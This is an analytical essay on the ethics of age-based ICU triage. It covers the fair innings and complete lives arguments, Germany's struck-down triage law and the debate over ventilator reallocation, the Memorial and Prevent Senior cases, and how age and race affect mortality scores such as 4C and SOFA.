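The fair innings argument holds that everyone should have, as far as possible, an equal chance to live through the stages of life. It therefore considers how much life people have already had, not how much they have left. Tomas has had his youth, his middle years and some of his old age. If Nora dies now, she will have missed much of what he has enjoyed, so she has the stronger claim. The Dutch federations based their age groups on this argument. It does not require judging Tomas to be frail, useless or already as good as dead, and it would apply equally however much he was admired.

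Van Ark replied that all human beings are fundamentally equal, so nobody may weigh one generation's interest in living on against another's. She added that neither the state nor doctors have special authority on what a life is worth to the person living it. Tomas, for instance, may want his next nine years as much as Nora wants her next 35.

The reply is effective against anyone who thinks old people's lives are worth less, but defenders of fair innings do not claim that. They disagree with van Ark about what equality requires. She wanted two people who need a bed today to have an equal chance of getting it, while they want to make people's chances more equal over their whole lives, which means favouring the person who has had fewer years of life. Persad and colleagues object that a lottery ignores too much, because it could favour someone who will gain four months over someone who will gain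 40 years. This criticism is weaker against van Ark's own proposal, since she would have used a lottery only when no other fair criterion was left.

In *Standing By Our Principles*, a reply to critics, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) argue that choosing one patient in a shortage does not deny that the other is a person. Choosing between an infant and an adolescent for a scarce vaccine is much more painful than choosing between a person and a pig, and they take that pain as a sign that both the infant and the adolescent have full moral status. Distress is therefore a rough way to tell triage from social death. A team that is distressed about turning Tomas away still regards him as one of the living. The staff Timmermans watched, who announced a patient's time of death ten minutes in advance, showed much less distress. But the absence of distress is weak evidence, because doctors who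 make such choices every day may become numb to them.

### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues examined eight principles in 2009 and concluded that none was enough alone. They entirely rejected admission in order of arrival, because it favours people who are well off and well connected, and treating the sickest first, because it ignores prognosis and people who will become just as sick later. Their complete lives system combines priority for younger people with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries. It also gives some weight to usefulness in an emergency, for instance to workers who make a vaccine. They are wary of judging social worth more generally, as a Seattle committee did in the 1960s when it allocated scarce dialysis machines partly in favour of parents and churchgoers.

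In this system, priority rises through childhood, levels off in young adulthood and then falls, so people between about 15 and 40 come first. The three authors think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old baby, because the 20-year-old has a more developed personality, has begun projects she cannot finish, and has received years of care and education. They count only the care and education to which everyone is entitled, such as basic schooling, so an expensive education earns no extra priority.

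Nora is slightly past the age of highest priority but has not yet had a complete life, while Tomas probably has. The length of a complete life can vary with a society's usual lifespan, and in one of their examples someone who could live to 70 has a chance of a complete life. They would therefore favour Nora unless her prognosis were much worse than his, though they give no formula for how much worse.

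Kerstein and Bognar complained that the system offered too little guidance and proposed balancing its principles by comparing ratios. In their reply, Persad and colleagues tested the proposal on a choice between saving two people for 30 years each and saving 80 people for a week each. The first option would gain 60 life-years and the second about 1.6, a ratio of 37.5 to one. The second option would save 40 times as many people. Because 40 is larger than 37.5, the proposal would give the 80 people their extra week and let the two die. Persad and colleagues find this hard to accept, and argue that any exact formula will have surprising results in some cases. That seems right, but the system settles easy cases and still allows several answers in hard ones, so a hospital that adopted it would need to write its own rules for those.

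The disability problem also recurs here, and it is worse. One case in Persad and colleagues' reply involves three 18-year-olds, only one of whom can live to 70. They would give the organs to that one, because the other two have no chance of a complete life. But the other two are just as young and will die having lived much less than most people. The argument began with sympathy for people who have had too little life, yet in this case it denies organs to those who will have the least.

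### The effect on how people see the old

An age rule affects people who never need intensive care. Carrieri and colleagues accept that doctors may take age into account, but argue that fixed cut-offs set generations against each other and encourage old people to see their own deaths as a good thing. They connect the Italian recommendation with older proposals, including the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan's suggested cut-off for some treatments and other writers' idea of a "duty to die". Ezekiel Emanuel, who devised the complete lives system with two colleagues, had said he would refuse curative treatment after the age of 75. In the spring of 2020 the lieutenant governor of Texas, who was about to turn 70, said he was willing to risk his life to protect the economy for his grandchildren.

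Emanuel's plan and the Texan's offer concerned their own lives, and people may make such choices freely. But Simmons's ethnographic sources show how an offer can become an expectation. If hospitals had a published limit of 75, a woman of 76 who wanted a ventilator might feel she had to apologise.

The Dutch evidence counts somewhat against this worry, since the organisations that van Ark consulted understood the use of age groups and objected mainly to how coarse they were. These organisations may not have represented care-home residents or people with dementia.

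Carrieri and colleagues also defend old people on the grounds that they are useful. They point out that Americans aged 50 or over make up 35 percent of the population and produce 40 percent of the national income. This defence is risky because it accepts that a person's claim to care depends on what they contribute. Tomas, at 78, may contribute very little, and many of the societies that Simmons and Glascock studied stopped protecting old people once that was true of them.

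### Everyone passes through every age

Defenders of age rules answer the charge of discrimination by arguing that a rule favouring people of 45 over people of 78 will favour each of us at one time and count against us at another, whereas a rule favouring men over women would favour the same people all their lives. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued on these grounds that treating different ages differently need not mean treating persons unequally. He added that a prudent person who had to spread a fixed amount of life-saving care over a lifetime would put more of it into the earlier years, to improve the chance of growing old. Haas and colleagues similarly conclude that the rule is the same for everyone because everyone's claim declines with age.

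This is a convincing answer to the comparison with racism or sexism. But as van Ark pointed out, the fact that everyone ages is not in itself a reason to prefer the young. That reason has to come from fair innings or from Daniels's prudent planner argument, which requires the rule to be in force for a whole lifetime. If Tomas was 78 in 2020, he was 45 in 1987, when no such rule gave him priority. The rule would count against him in old age without ever having protected him. A defender of fair innings can reply that he has had those years regardless of whether a rule protected him.

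Not everyone lives through every age, either. A woman with a condition that will kill her at 52 never becomes old. The rule treats her well while she is young, unless doctors also consider how many years she has left to live. In that case she loses priority in youth and does not live to an old age that could make up for it.

The answer also applies only to limits based on age itself. An age limit of 80 would at least apply to everyone who lived that long, including the people who wrote it. Madrid's officials instead chose dependence and residence in a care home as their criteria, and many people live to 90 without meeting either.

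## Taking a ventilator from one patient for another: Germany's triage law

In December 2022 Germany passed the kind of law that van Ark had wanted for the Netherlands. If an epidemic left hospitals short of intensive care beds, doctors could not use age to choose between patients. The law also banned reallocation, which means taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2025 without deciding whether the ban on reallocation was right.

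### The order to protect disabled people

Nine people brought the first case in 2020. One of them, a man of 29, had had a stroke two days after birth and needed help in every part of his life. A woman of 33 with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, used a wheelchair and advised other disabled people for a living. Another woman with the same disease needed a ventilator for eight hours every night. The nine feared that doctors would underestimate their chances in a triage, and complained that parliament had done nothing to prevent this.

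The court refused an urgent order in July 2020 because no shortage of beds was expected at the time. On 16 December 2021 it ruled for eight of the nine complainants in *Benachteiligungsrisiken von Menschen mit Behinderung in der Triage* (2021). It held that parliament had breached the constitution's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability and had to act without delay.

At the time, hospitals mostly relied on recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, which gave priority to patients who were more likely to survive their current illness. The judges did not object to that aim, but they worried about how doctors would estimate survival. Under the recommendations, doctors were to consider other illnesses and frailty, and they might too readily assume that a disabled person had such illnesses or would recover badly. Experts told the court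 that doctors often misjudge the lives of disabled people and unconsciously stereotype them. On this evidence the judges found a risk of discrimination, but they did not find that any doctor had discriminated.

The constitution's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination includes disability but not age. However, the judges defined disability broadly, as any lasting and more than slight impairment of a person's ability to live independently, whatever the cause. Many frail old people would meet that definition, but a fit 85-year-old would not.

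The judges let parliament choose the means. It could set criteria for triage, require more than one doctor to decide, or make rules on record-keeping and training.

### What section 5c required

Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by the patient's current and short-term chance of survival. According to *Germany*, a Library of Congress summary of the law, two doctors with at least two years' experience of intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The rules applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so they would not have covered a shortage caused solely by an earthquake.

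The section barred doctors from considering disability, age or frailty, and its wording treated them as factors with no effect on short-term survival. But age does affect a COVID-19 patient's chance of surviving the next few weeks. A doctor could obey only by estimating survival less accurately or by relying on proxies for age, such as failing kidneys.

The section also excluded from triage any bed or ventilator that doctors had already allocated. An earlier health ministry draft would have allowed reallocation if three specialists agreed, but the minister, Karl Lauterbach, dropped that provision after protests.

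Section 5c governed choices between patients a hospital was considering for intensive care. The 2021 ruling mentions press reports of a "triage before the triage" in German care homes, which the parliament's health committee had discussed behind closed doors that March. A rule about ventilators would not have helped residents who never left their care homes, such as Alejina in Madrid, whose home could not send her to hospital.

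### Why the court struck the law down

Fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the section, with support from the doctors' union Marburger Bund. They argued that it violated their freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession. The court dismissed the argument about conscience because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without identifying a particular treatment decision. It accepted that deciding whether and how to treat a patient is part of a doctor's professional freedom, which only a valid law may restrict.

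On 23 September 2025 the judges held, by six votes to two, that section 5c was invalid because the federation had no power to pass it. The federation may pass laws to fight communicable diseases, but in the majority's view, allocating ventilators deals with the consequences of an epidemic and does not fight the disease. Powers that the constitution does not give to the federation belong to the 16 states.

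The notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares the whole section void, so it counts as never having been in effect.

Because the federation lacked the power to make the rules, the judges did not examine their content, including whether a law may forbid reallocation or whether short-term survival should be the only criterion. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) points out the awkward result that the court told "the legislature" it had failed in its duty, then four years later told the same parliament that it was not the legislature responsible.

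The medical chamber in Bremen had opposed the ban on reallocation since November 2022 because it feared that doctors would be unable to act. In the chamber's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), its president welcomed the decision but regretted that the judges had not discussed the substance of the rules.

### What the states have done since

Two days after the court published its decision, the federal and state disability commissioners used *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) to ask the states for uniform rules. In January 2022, Berlin's state government had told a member of the city's parliament that only the federation could propose a triage law. When the same member asked again in November 2025, the government answered that Berlin would now work with the other states on a common rule, according to the reply printed in Rissmann's *Gesetzentwurf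 zur sogenannten Triage* (2025). A month later, replying to Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), it added that all 16 states needed the same rules.

In April 2026, the German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, published its demands in *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. The council wants to keep the ban on reallocation and have the law name older people who need care as a protected group. It also wants hospitals to have trained patient representatives for triage, and doctors to record the reasons for each decision.

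In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a law to protect disabled people in triage and give doctors legal certainty. This was more than four years after the court had demanded action without delay. According to the minutes, Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they did not agree on what the law should contain. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law themselves or whether it has to be federal, and the opinion is also to propose a text.

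### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose Irene is on a hospital's last ventilator and has a 20 percent chance of surviving if she stays on it. Paul then arrives, and he would have an 80 percent chance with the ventilator. No other hospital can take either of them, and each will die without it.

In a hundred such cases, about 20 patients survive if doctors leave the ventilator with Irene, and about 80 survive if they move it to Paul. Moving it saves about 60 more people, but about 20 patients in Irene's position who would have recovered die because doctors took their ventilator away.

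Section 5c would have left the ventilator with Irene. If she and Paul had arrived in the same hour, while the machine was free, Paul would have received it. The order of arrival therefore decided who lived, a principle that Persad and colleagues rejected entirely.

In a full intensive care unit, several patients seldom compete for one free bed. Beds become free one at a time, and the next patient who needs one may take it before anyone with better prospects arrives. Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argues that the ban on reallocation made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. That is somewhat too strong, since several people may be waiting when a bed becomes free in a severe wave, but the ban certainly reduced how many decisions the survival criterion applied to.

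The Disability Council would limit the criterion further. If several patients have a real chance of surviving intensive care, it does not want doctors to rank them by that chance. Paul would then have no priority over Irene even if they arrived together. The council does not propose another way to choose. With a lottery, about 50 patients in a hundred such pairs would survive, compared with 80 if Paul always got the machine. The council accepts that fewer patients would survive because it thinks doctors who compare percentages are more likely to bring in their assumptions about disability.

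Doctors' estimates are also less certain than they look. If doctors had misjudged both patients and the true chances were 45 and 55 percent, reallocation would save only ten more people in a hundred cases, and 45 who would have recovered would lose their ventilators. Repeated reallocation also wastes treatment. If Irene has had ten days on the ventilator and needs only three more, Paul may need it for far longer. If Paul can then lose it to a third patient with a 90 percent chance, fewer patients complete their treatment.

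### The case for treating withdrawing and withholding alike

In ordinary medicine, most ethicists see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and withholding it. In 2020 Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and several colleagues extended this view to shortages, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that taking a ventilator from one patient to save others is not an act of killing and does not require the patient's consent, though hospitals should warn patients on admission that it may happen.

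The American philosopher James Rachels had given a more general argument in the same journal in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him under if necessary. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, although he only let the boy die. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

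The example is persuasive about Smith and Jones, but both have a monstrous motive, so it doesn't show that the difference between killing and letting die is unimportant when the motives are good. A doctor who cannot save everyone may let a patient die to treat two others, but may not kill a patient to get organs for two others, although the numbers and the motive are the same.

There is also a practical argument for equivalence that directly concerns old people. If doctors can never take back a ventilator, they may hesitate to give one to a patient with doubtful prospects, in case a better candidate arrives that evening. Being able to withdraw it lets them try it on that patient for a few days. A ban on reallocation protects Irene once she is on the machine, but may make her less likely to be put on it. The refusals in Madrid, the Netherlands and Sweden mostly happened before intensive care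 began, so old people might lose more from this caution than they gain from the ban.

Someone who did not know which patient they would be might also prefer reallocation. With an equal chance of being Irene or Paul, they would have a 10 percent chance of surviving if Irene keeps the ventilator and a 40 percent chance if Paul gets it. But many people do know which patient they would be. A woman with severe muscular atrophy can expect doctors to put her in Irene's position, so she has little reason to accept a rule because it would benefit someone who could be either patient.

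### The case that reallocation kills

The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that killing can be worse than letting die because negative duties, such as not injuring people, are usually stricter than positive duties, such as helping them. In one of her examples, doctors are about to give a patient a huge dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of that dose. She thought the doctors should save the five, because they owe all six the same duty to help. But they may not kill a person for spare parts to save five, because that would breach a negative duty to fulfil a positive one.

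If Irene and Paul arrive together, their case resembles Foot's drug example. Once Irene is on the ventilator, opponents of reallocation consider it closer to the spare parts example, because Paul has a claim to help but Irene has a claim not to have her life support interfered with. In the drug example, the doctors have not yet given the drug to anyone, so it does not settle whether switching off a ventilator counts as interfering with a patient or as ceasing to help her.

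The American philosopher Jeff McMahan addressed that question in a 1993 article in the journal *Ethics*. He argued that whether withdrawing aid counts as killing depends largely on who provided the aid and whether it still requires their effort. In his example, a firefighter puts a net under a person who is jumping from a burning building. McMahan held that an enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, while a firefighter who moves it to catch two other people lets the jumper die.

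The hospital supplies the electricity, oxygen, drugs and round-the-clock nursing that a ventilator needs. By McMahan's test, a doctor who moves the machine on the hospital's behalf lets Irene die, whereas Paul's brother would kill her if he sneaked in and unplugged it. This seems right, and it explains why the same physical act can be killing in one case and not in another. But letting someone die can still be a serious wrong, particularly if one has promised to help them.

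McMahan's test also depends on withdrawal returning Irene to her earlier condition, which it may not do. Doctors usually sedate a patient before putting in a breathing tube, and the breathing muscles weaken after days on a ventilator. She might have had some chance of surviving on an ordinary ward with an oxygen mask and lost it by accepting ventilation. If so, doctors who take the machine away leave her worse off than if they had never helped.

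### Intention, consent and prior claim

In 2020 three American physicians and ethicists, Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley, called ventilator allocation the hardest kind of triage, because patients usually die within minutes of losing the machine. They worried about the distress of clinicians who had to withdraw ventilators for reasons unrelated to the patient's good, and recommended that a separate committee make the decision.

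One way to test the doctor's intention is to ask what the doctor would do if Irene unexpectedly went on breathing by herself. A doctor who only wanted the ventilator for Paul would be relieved and would treat her on the ward. A doctor who gave her a lethal injection because she was still alive would have been aiming at her death. Intention alone doesn't settle whether someone may take the ventilator, because Paul's brother may also hope that Irene survives and he still has no right to take it.

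Consent makes a greater difference. If Irene has said that she does not want to continue treatment, doctors may stop it whether or not Paul is waiting. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this view in 2010, when it acquitted a lawyer who had advised a woman to cut her comatose mother's feeding tube. The mother had earlier said that she did not want such treatment. The judges held that ending treatment in line with the patient's wishes is lawful whether it takes an act, such as cutting a tube, or an omission.

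A hospital could also ask for consent in advance, by offering Irene the ventilator for five days with a review afterwards. She would know the terms, and doctors who withdrew it would not be breaking a promise. Her consent would be a weaker justification for withdrawal if her only alternative was no ventilator. By the time of the review she would probably be sedated and unable to object, so her family or a representative would have to speak for her.

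The strength of Irene's prior claim depends on how she got the machine. A hospital ventilator is shared equipment, and arriving on Monday instead of Tuesday is mostly luck. The woman in the German case who uses a ventilator every night has a much stronger claim, because the device is part of her daily life. If she went to hospital with pneumonia and doctors gave her own machine to Paul, almost nobody would call that letting her die.

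Between these extremes, reallocation looks defensible if the difference in prognosis is large and well founded, patients have known the rule since admission, and someone other than the treating doctor decides. Irene's 20 percent against Paul's 80 could meet that standard. But it would be hard for an overcrowded hospital to meet, and a legislator who doubts that hospitals would meet it has a reasonable argument for a ban.

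### What doctors risk in criminal law

If Irene and Paul arrive together, the doctor has a duty to treat both but can treat only one, and German criminal law does not punish a failure to do the impossible. If Irene is already on the ventilator, the doctor can avoid killing her by leaving her on it. Many German lawyers therefore hold that the duty not to kill her comes before the duty to rescue Paul, and that taking the ventilator from her without her consent is manslaughter, which carries at least five years in prison.

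The German Ethics Council, which advises the government, took a similar position in March 2020. It considered reallocation unlawful, but expected the courts to be lenient with a doctor who had decided conscientiously. Some criminal lawyers disagree. They regard ventilation as a treatment the doctor has to keep providing hour by hour, so the doctor still has two duties to treat and may choose the patient with the better chance.

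The court's 2025 decision did not resolve this. The law firm Heuking, in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), advises that prosecutors can no longer base a charge on a departure from section 5c, which reduces doctors' risk, though probably only until the states pass new rules. Doctors must still meet professional standards of care, even if they choose the patient with the best chance of survival. This advice concerns allocation in general. The risk falls less for reallocation. The ban has gone, but nothing has made the practice lawful, and the risk of a manslaughter charge came from the criminal code and existed before section 5c.

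American doctors faced similar uncertainty in 2020. The lawyers Glenn Cohen and Andrew Crespo wrote a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* with Douglas White, whose triage system gives priority to younger patients. They warned that withdrawing a ventilator without consent could in principle count as criminal homicide. They thought withholding one was less risky and prosecution was unlikely in either case, but still urged states to give immunity to clinicians who followed a triage protocol in good faith.

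### Memorial Medical Center

American prosecutors had already investigated deaths in a hospital emergency, though nobody there had taken ventilators from those patients to give to others. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, floodwater surrounded Memorial Medical Center, the generators failed, and the heat became extreme. Staff had to decide who would leave first by boat or helicopter. The journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed those days in *Five Days at Memorial* (2013).

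The doctors put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last. One doctor told Fink that he thought these patients had the least to lose. But such an order means only that a patient does not want CPR if their heart stops, not that they want to stay behind in a flooded building, so the doctors were using it as a proxy for a life that was nearly over.

After the evacuation, workers found 45 bodies in the hospital. Tests detected morphine, the sedative midazolam or both in more than twenty of them. In July 2006 Louisiana's attorney general had the surgeon Anna Pou and two nurses arrested, alleging that they had killed four patients with these drugs. One of the four, Emmett Everett, was 61, paralysed and very heavy, but conscious. Two others were about 90. Pou denied murder and said she had meant to relieve suffering.

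Prosecutors did not charge the nurses, who testified to a grand jury under immunity. In July 2007 the jurors declined to indict Pou, so the case against her ended without a trial and no court determined why the four patients died. The hospital's owner later settled a civil suit over conditions there for $25 million.

Another doctor told Fink that he had knowingly hastened the death of a 79-year-old woman with morphine, partly so that the nurses caring for her could leave. Nobody charged him. His account is better evidence of intention than anything alleged against Pou, and it comes closest to reallocation, since he wanted to free the nurses for other work. But he would not have freed them if she had lived, whereas a doctor who moves a ventilator achieves his purpose even if the first patient survives.

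### Prevent Senior

In Brazil the accusations concerned the managers of Prevent Senior, a São Paulo company that insures mainly older people and runs its own hospitals. In September 2021 Bruna Morato, a lawyer for twelve of its doctors, told a Senate inquiry into the pandemic that the company had given COVID-19 patients unproven drugs without proper consent. She also alleged that people there said a death was also a discharge, and that staff had reduced the oxygen of patients who had been in intensive care for a certain number of days to free beds.

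One patient, Tadeu Frederico de Andrade, who was 65, testified that doctors had wanted to move him from intensive care to palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than recovery. His daughters refused, and he recovered. If his account is accurate, the doctors were mistaken about his prognosis and would have acted against his family's wishes, but it does not establish that they wanted his bed for another patient.

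The company denied wrongdoing and accused former doctors of manipulating data. In October 2021 the Senate inquiry recommended criminal charges against the company's executive director, its owners and several doctors. A Brazilian parliamentary inquiry can recommend charges, but only prosecutors can bring them and only courts can convict.

In early 2024 federal, state and labour prosecutors jointly sued the company in the labour courts for about 940 million reais in damages. Their case was mainly about the unproven drugs and the treatment of staff, some of whom had allegedly worked while infected. No criminal court had by then found that anyone at Prevent Senior had hastened a patient's death.

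## How age enters triage scores and predictive models

The triage rules in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands all depended on estimates of a patient's chance of survival, and Germany's section 5c required doctors to make that estimate without considering age. A mortality score or a computer model can produce the estimate from a patient's record. Both give age an exact weight, even if that weight is zero, so researchers can measure how age affects the ranking and what changes when it is removed.

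### How researchers build a score

To build a mortality score, researchers use the records of past patients to find measurements that separate those who died from those who survived, then turn the strength of each link into points. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) did this in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, with data on 35,463 adults who entered British hospitals between February and May 2020, about a third of whom died. They began with 41 measurements from the day of admission, dropped those often missing from the records, and kept the eight that best predicted death. A regression model, which estimates how much each factor changes the risk when the others stay the same, gave each of the eight a weight. They then scaled the weights to whole points that a doctor could add up at the bedside.

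The 4C Mortality Score runs from 0 to 21, and a higher score means a higher risk of death. Age can add up to 7 points: none below 50, 2 for people in their fifties, 4 in their sixties, 6 in their seventies and 7 from the age of 80. The other variables are sex, the number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness and two blood tests, and none of them adds more than 3 points.

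A woman of 82 with no other illness and normal measurements scores 7. A man of 45 who has diabetes, breathes 24 times a minute, and has low blood oxygen and moderate inflammation scores 6. A hospital that ranked patients by this score would put him just ahead of her, although he is much sicker that day. The highest possible score without age points is 14, so nobody under 50 can reach the highest-risk group (15 or more), in which 62 percent of patients died. Nobody aged 80 or over can be in the lowest-risk group (0 to 3), in which 1 percent died.

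Researchers usually judge a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 good. The 4C score reached 0.77 in a second group of 22,361 patients. A machine-learning model that could use many more variables reached 0.78, so the simpler bedside score performed almost as well.

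The AUROC measures only how well a score ranks patients by risk, so a score can put them in the right order and still be badly wrong about how likely each is to die. Researchers also check calibration, which is how closely predicted death rates match actual ones.

### What happens without age

Most American triage protocols rank patients by the SOFA score, which does not include age. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, tested age and SOFA separately as predictors of death in hospital. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, examined what age adds to SOFA as a predictor. Their sample was 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals, chosen so that 90 percent had COVID-19, as might happen in a severe wave. They built their models on data from the 12 hospitals around Chicago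 (the derivation cohort) and checked them on data from the ten around St. Louis (the validation cohort).

| Patients | AUROC, SOFA alone | AUROC, age alone | AUROC, age and SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherak and colleagues: 2,648 hospital patients with COVID-19 | 0.679 | 0.795 | not tested |
| The 642 of them in intensive care | 0.562 | 0.698 | not tested |
| Sherak and colleagues: 75,601 intensive care patients, 2014–15 | 0.735 | 0.628 | not tested |
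| Hermsen and colleagues: derivation cohort | 0.61 | not tested | 0.66 |
| Hermsen and colleagues: validation cohort | 0.54 | not tested | 0.62 |

(The abstract by Hermsen and colleagues gives 0.66 for the validation cohort, but their results section gives 0.62.)

Among the COVID-19 patients, age predicted death better than the SOFA score, which rates the function of six organ systems. Only a third of the COVID-19 patients with SOFA scores of 6 or more died, although many guidelines treated such scores as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. Among the general intensive care patients, from before the pandemic, SOFA predicted death clearly better than age. The right weight for age therefore depends on the disease, and a score that researchers fitted to COVID-19 could mislead doctors after an earthquake.

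Even the best AUROC in the last two rows, 0.62, is modest. It means that in 38 of 100 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the score would rank the patient who died as the better prospect. The calibration figures show more clearly what SOFA misses. The supplement to *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* gives the death rate that SOFA alone predicted for each age group and the actual rate.

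| Age | Derivation: predicted | Derivation: actual | Validation: predicted | Validation: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 22.3% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| 40–50 | 22.9% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| 50–60 | 22.5% | 17.9% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| 60–70 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| 70–80 | 23.5% | 29.7% | 13.8% | 18.9% |
| Over 80 | 23.6% | 37.3% | 14.1% | 30.9% |

SOFA does not include age, and it assigned every age group nearly the same risk. In the validation cohort, patients over 80 were more than six times as likely to die as those under 40, yet a hospital that ranked by SOFA would have given the two groups about the same priority. Higher SOFA scores in that cohort also went with a slightly lower risk of death, the opposite of what the protocols assume, perhaps because the hospitals recorded some components differently.

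Hermsen and colleagues found that ten years of age raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 SOFA points did. Their combined score therefore adds 0.26 points to a patient's SOFA score for every year over 18. If Nora is 45 with a SOFA score of 12 and Tomas is 78 with a SOFA score of 4, New York's guidelines would put her in the lowest priority group and him in the highest. On the combined score she has 19.0 and he has 19.6, which gives her slightly higher priority. A gap that small means little in a score with an AUROC of 0.62, but the example shows how much age can change a patient's priority.

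Leaving age out of a triage score can lead to more deaths. In *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation based on 3,707 admissions for ventilation at hospitals in the Rochester area of New York State. It drew random pairs of patients, used a protocol to decide who got a ventilator, and counted the chosen patients as survivors if they had survived in reality. With one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by ten-year age groups saved 28.7 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery. New York's SOFA groups saved 13.2 more than a lottery, or about 15 fewer than the age groups. Two-thirds of the patients did not have COVID-19, which suggests that the advantage of using age is not limited to that disease.

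With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the advantage of allocating by age instead of by lottery fell to 5.6 lives saved per thousand. The simulation also assumed that everyone without a ventilator died and that no one's ventilator could be taken away.

The effect of age may also look larger in such records than it is, because doctors and families may stop treatment sooner when a patient is old, and the deaths that follow are attributed to age. Herington and colleagues did not adjust for do-not-resuscitate orders, and Hermsen and colleagues counted a transfer to hospice as a death. Decisions about care could therefore explain part of the difference between young and old patients, but are unlikely to explain most of it, given how steeply the death rate rises with age.

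### Black patients and the SOFA score

A score can also be unfair to a group without containing any variable for it. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 Black and White patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same SOFA score, so SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk.

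The most likely source of the difference is the kidney component. SOFA measures kidney function by creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equally healthy kidneys. Age also contributed, since the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the reason for admission.

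The effects of a triage protocol depend on where it sets its cutoffs. In the top priority group of one widely copied system from Pennsylvania, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients. Miller and colleagues found that raising the threshold for Black patients by about two points made the death rates equal. In a severe shortage, when only the top group gets treatment, the original threshold would have wrongly excluded 15.6 percent of Black patients.

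Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between Black and White patients with COVID-19 at the same SOFA scores, but their sample had only 673 Black patients and could easily have missed a small difference. Hermsen and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated mortality among Black patients, and that adding age reduced the overestimate only slightly. In the validation cohort, 12.0 percent of Black patients died, while SOFA predicted 13.6 percent and the score combining SOFA with age predicted 13.4 percent.

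Including age changes which groups get treatment. In the Rochester simulation, ranking by age gave a ventilator to 60 percent of Black patients, 65 percent of Hispanic patients and 47 percent of White patients, because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger. About three-quarters of the additional survivors were Black or Hispanic, although these two groups made up a fifth of the patients. New York's SOFA groups divided the ventilators almost equally, but fewer Black and Hispanic patients survived. Herington and colleagues suspect that their hospitals' patients were not typical of the region, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

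### A rule that a computer learned

All these protocols came from committees of clinicians and ethicists. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) instead used an algorithm to derive one from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients ventilated at a Bronx hospital system. The algorithm models how patients move between states of health at three points: when they first need a ventilator, after 48 hours and after 120. At each point it can give or continue ventilation, or refuse it. Each final outcome has a penalty, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. The researchers allowed only rules that fit on a small decision tree, so that doctors could follow them and the public could debate them.

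The rule that used only SOFA refused a ventilator to patients who scored 11 or more at the start, and withdrew it from those who scored 10 or more at the later points. In reality 543 of the 807 patients died, and the hospitals never ran out of ventilators. In the simulation, with only 180 ventilators, about 574 died under the learned rule, 583 under New York's complicated guidelines and 585 with no triage, when patients were served in order of arrival.

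New York's protocol turned away the wrong patients at the start. More than 40 percent of those it refused would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33 percent of all patients, so refusing patients at random would have done less harm. Every protocol chose better after 48 hours or more. In these simulations, a ban on reallocation like Germany's would have ruled out the protocols' best decisions.

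Adding age to the learned rule made it worse, which seems to contradict Hermsen and colleagues. The rule with age refused about 234 patients instead of 192, and some of the additional patients would have survived. The more convincing explanation from Grand-Clément and colleagues is that each additional variable splits the 807 patients into smaller groups, leaving the algorithm too few cases in each to estimate the risk. Hermsen and colleagues had nearly ten times as many patients and fitted a much simpler model. Grand-Clément and colleagues also suggest that age may not predict COVID-19 deaths well, but the survivors in their own data were significantly younger.

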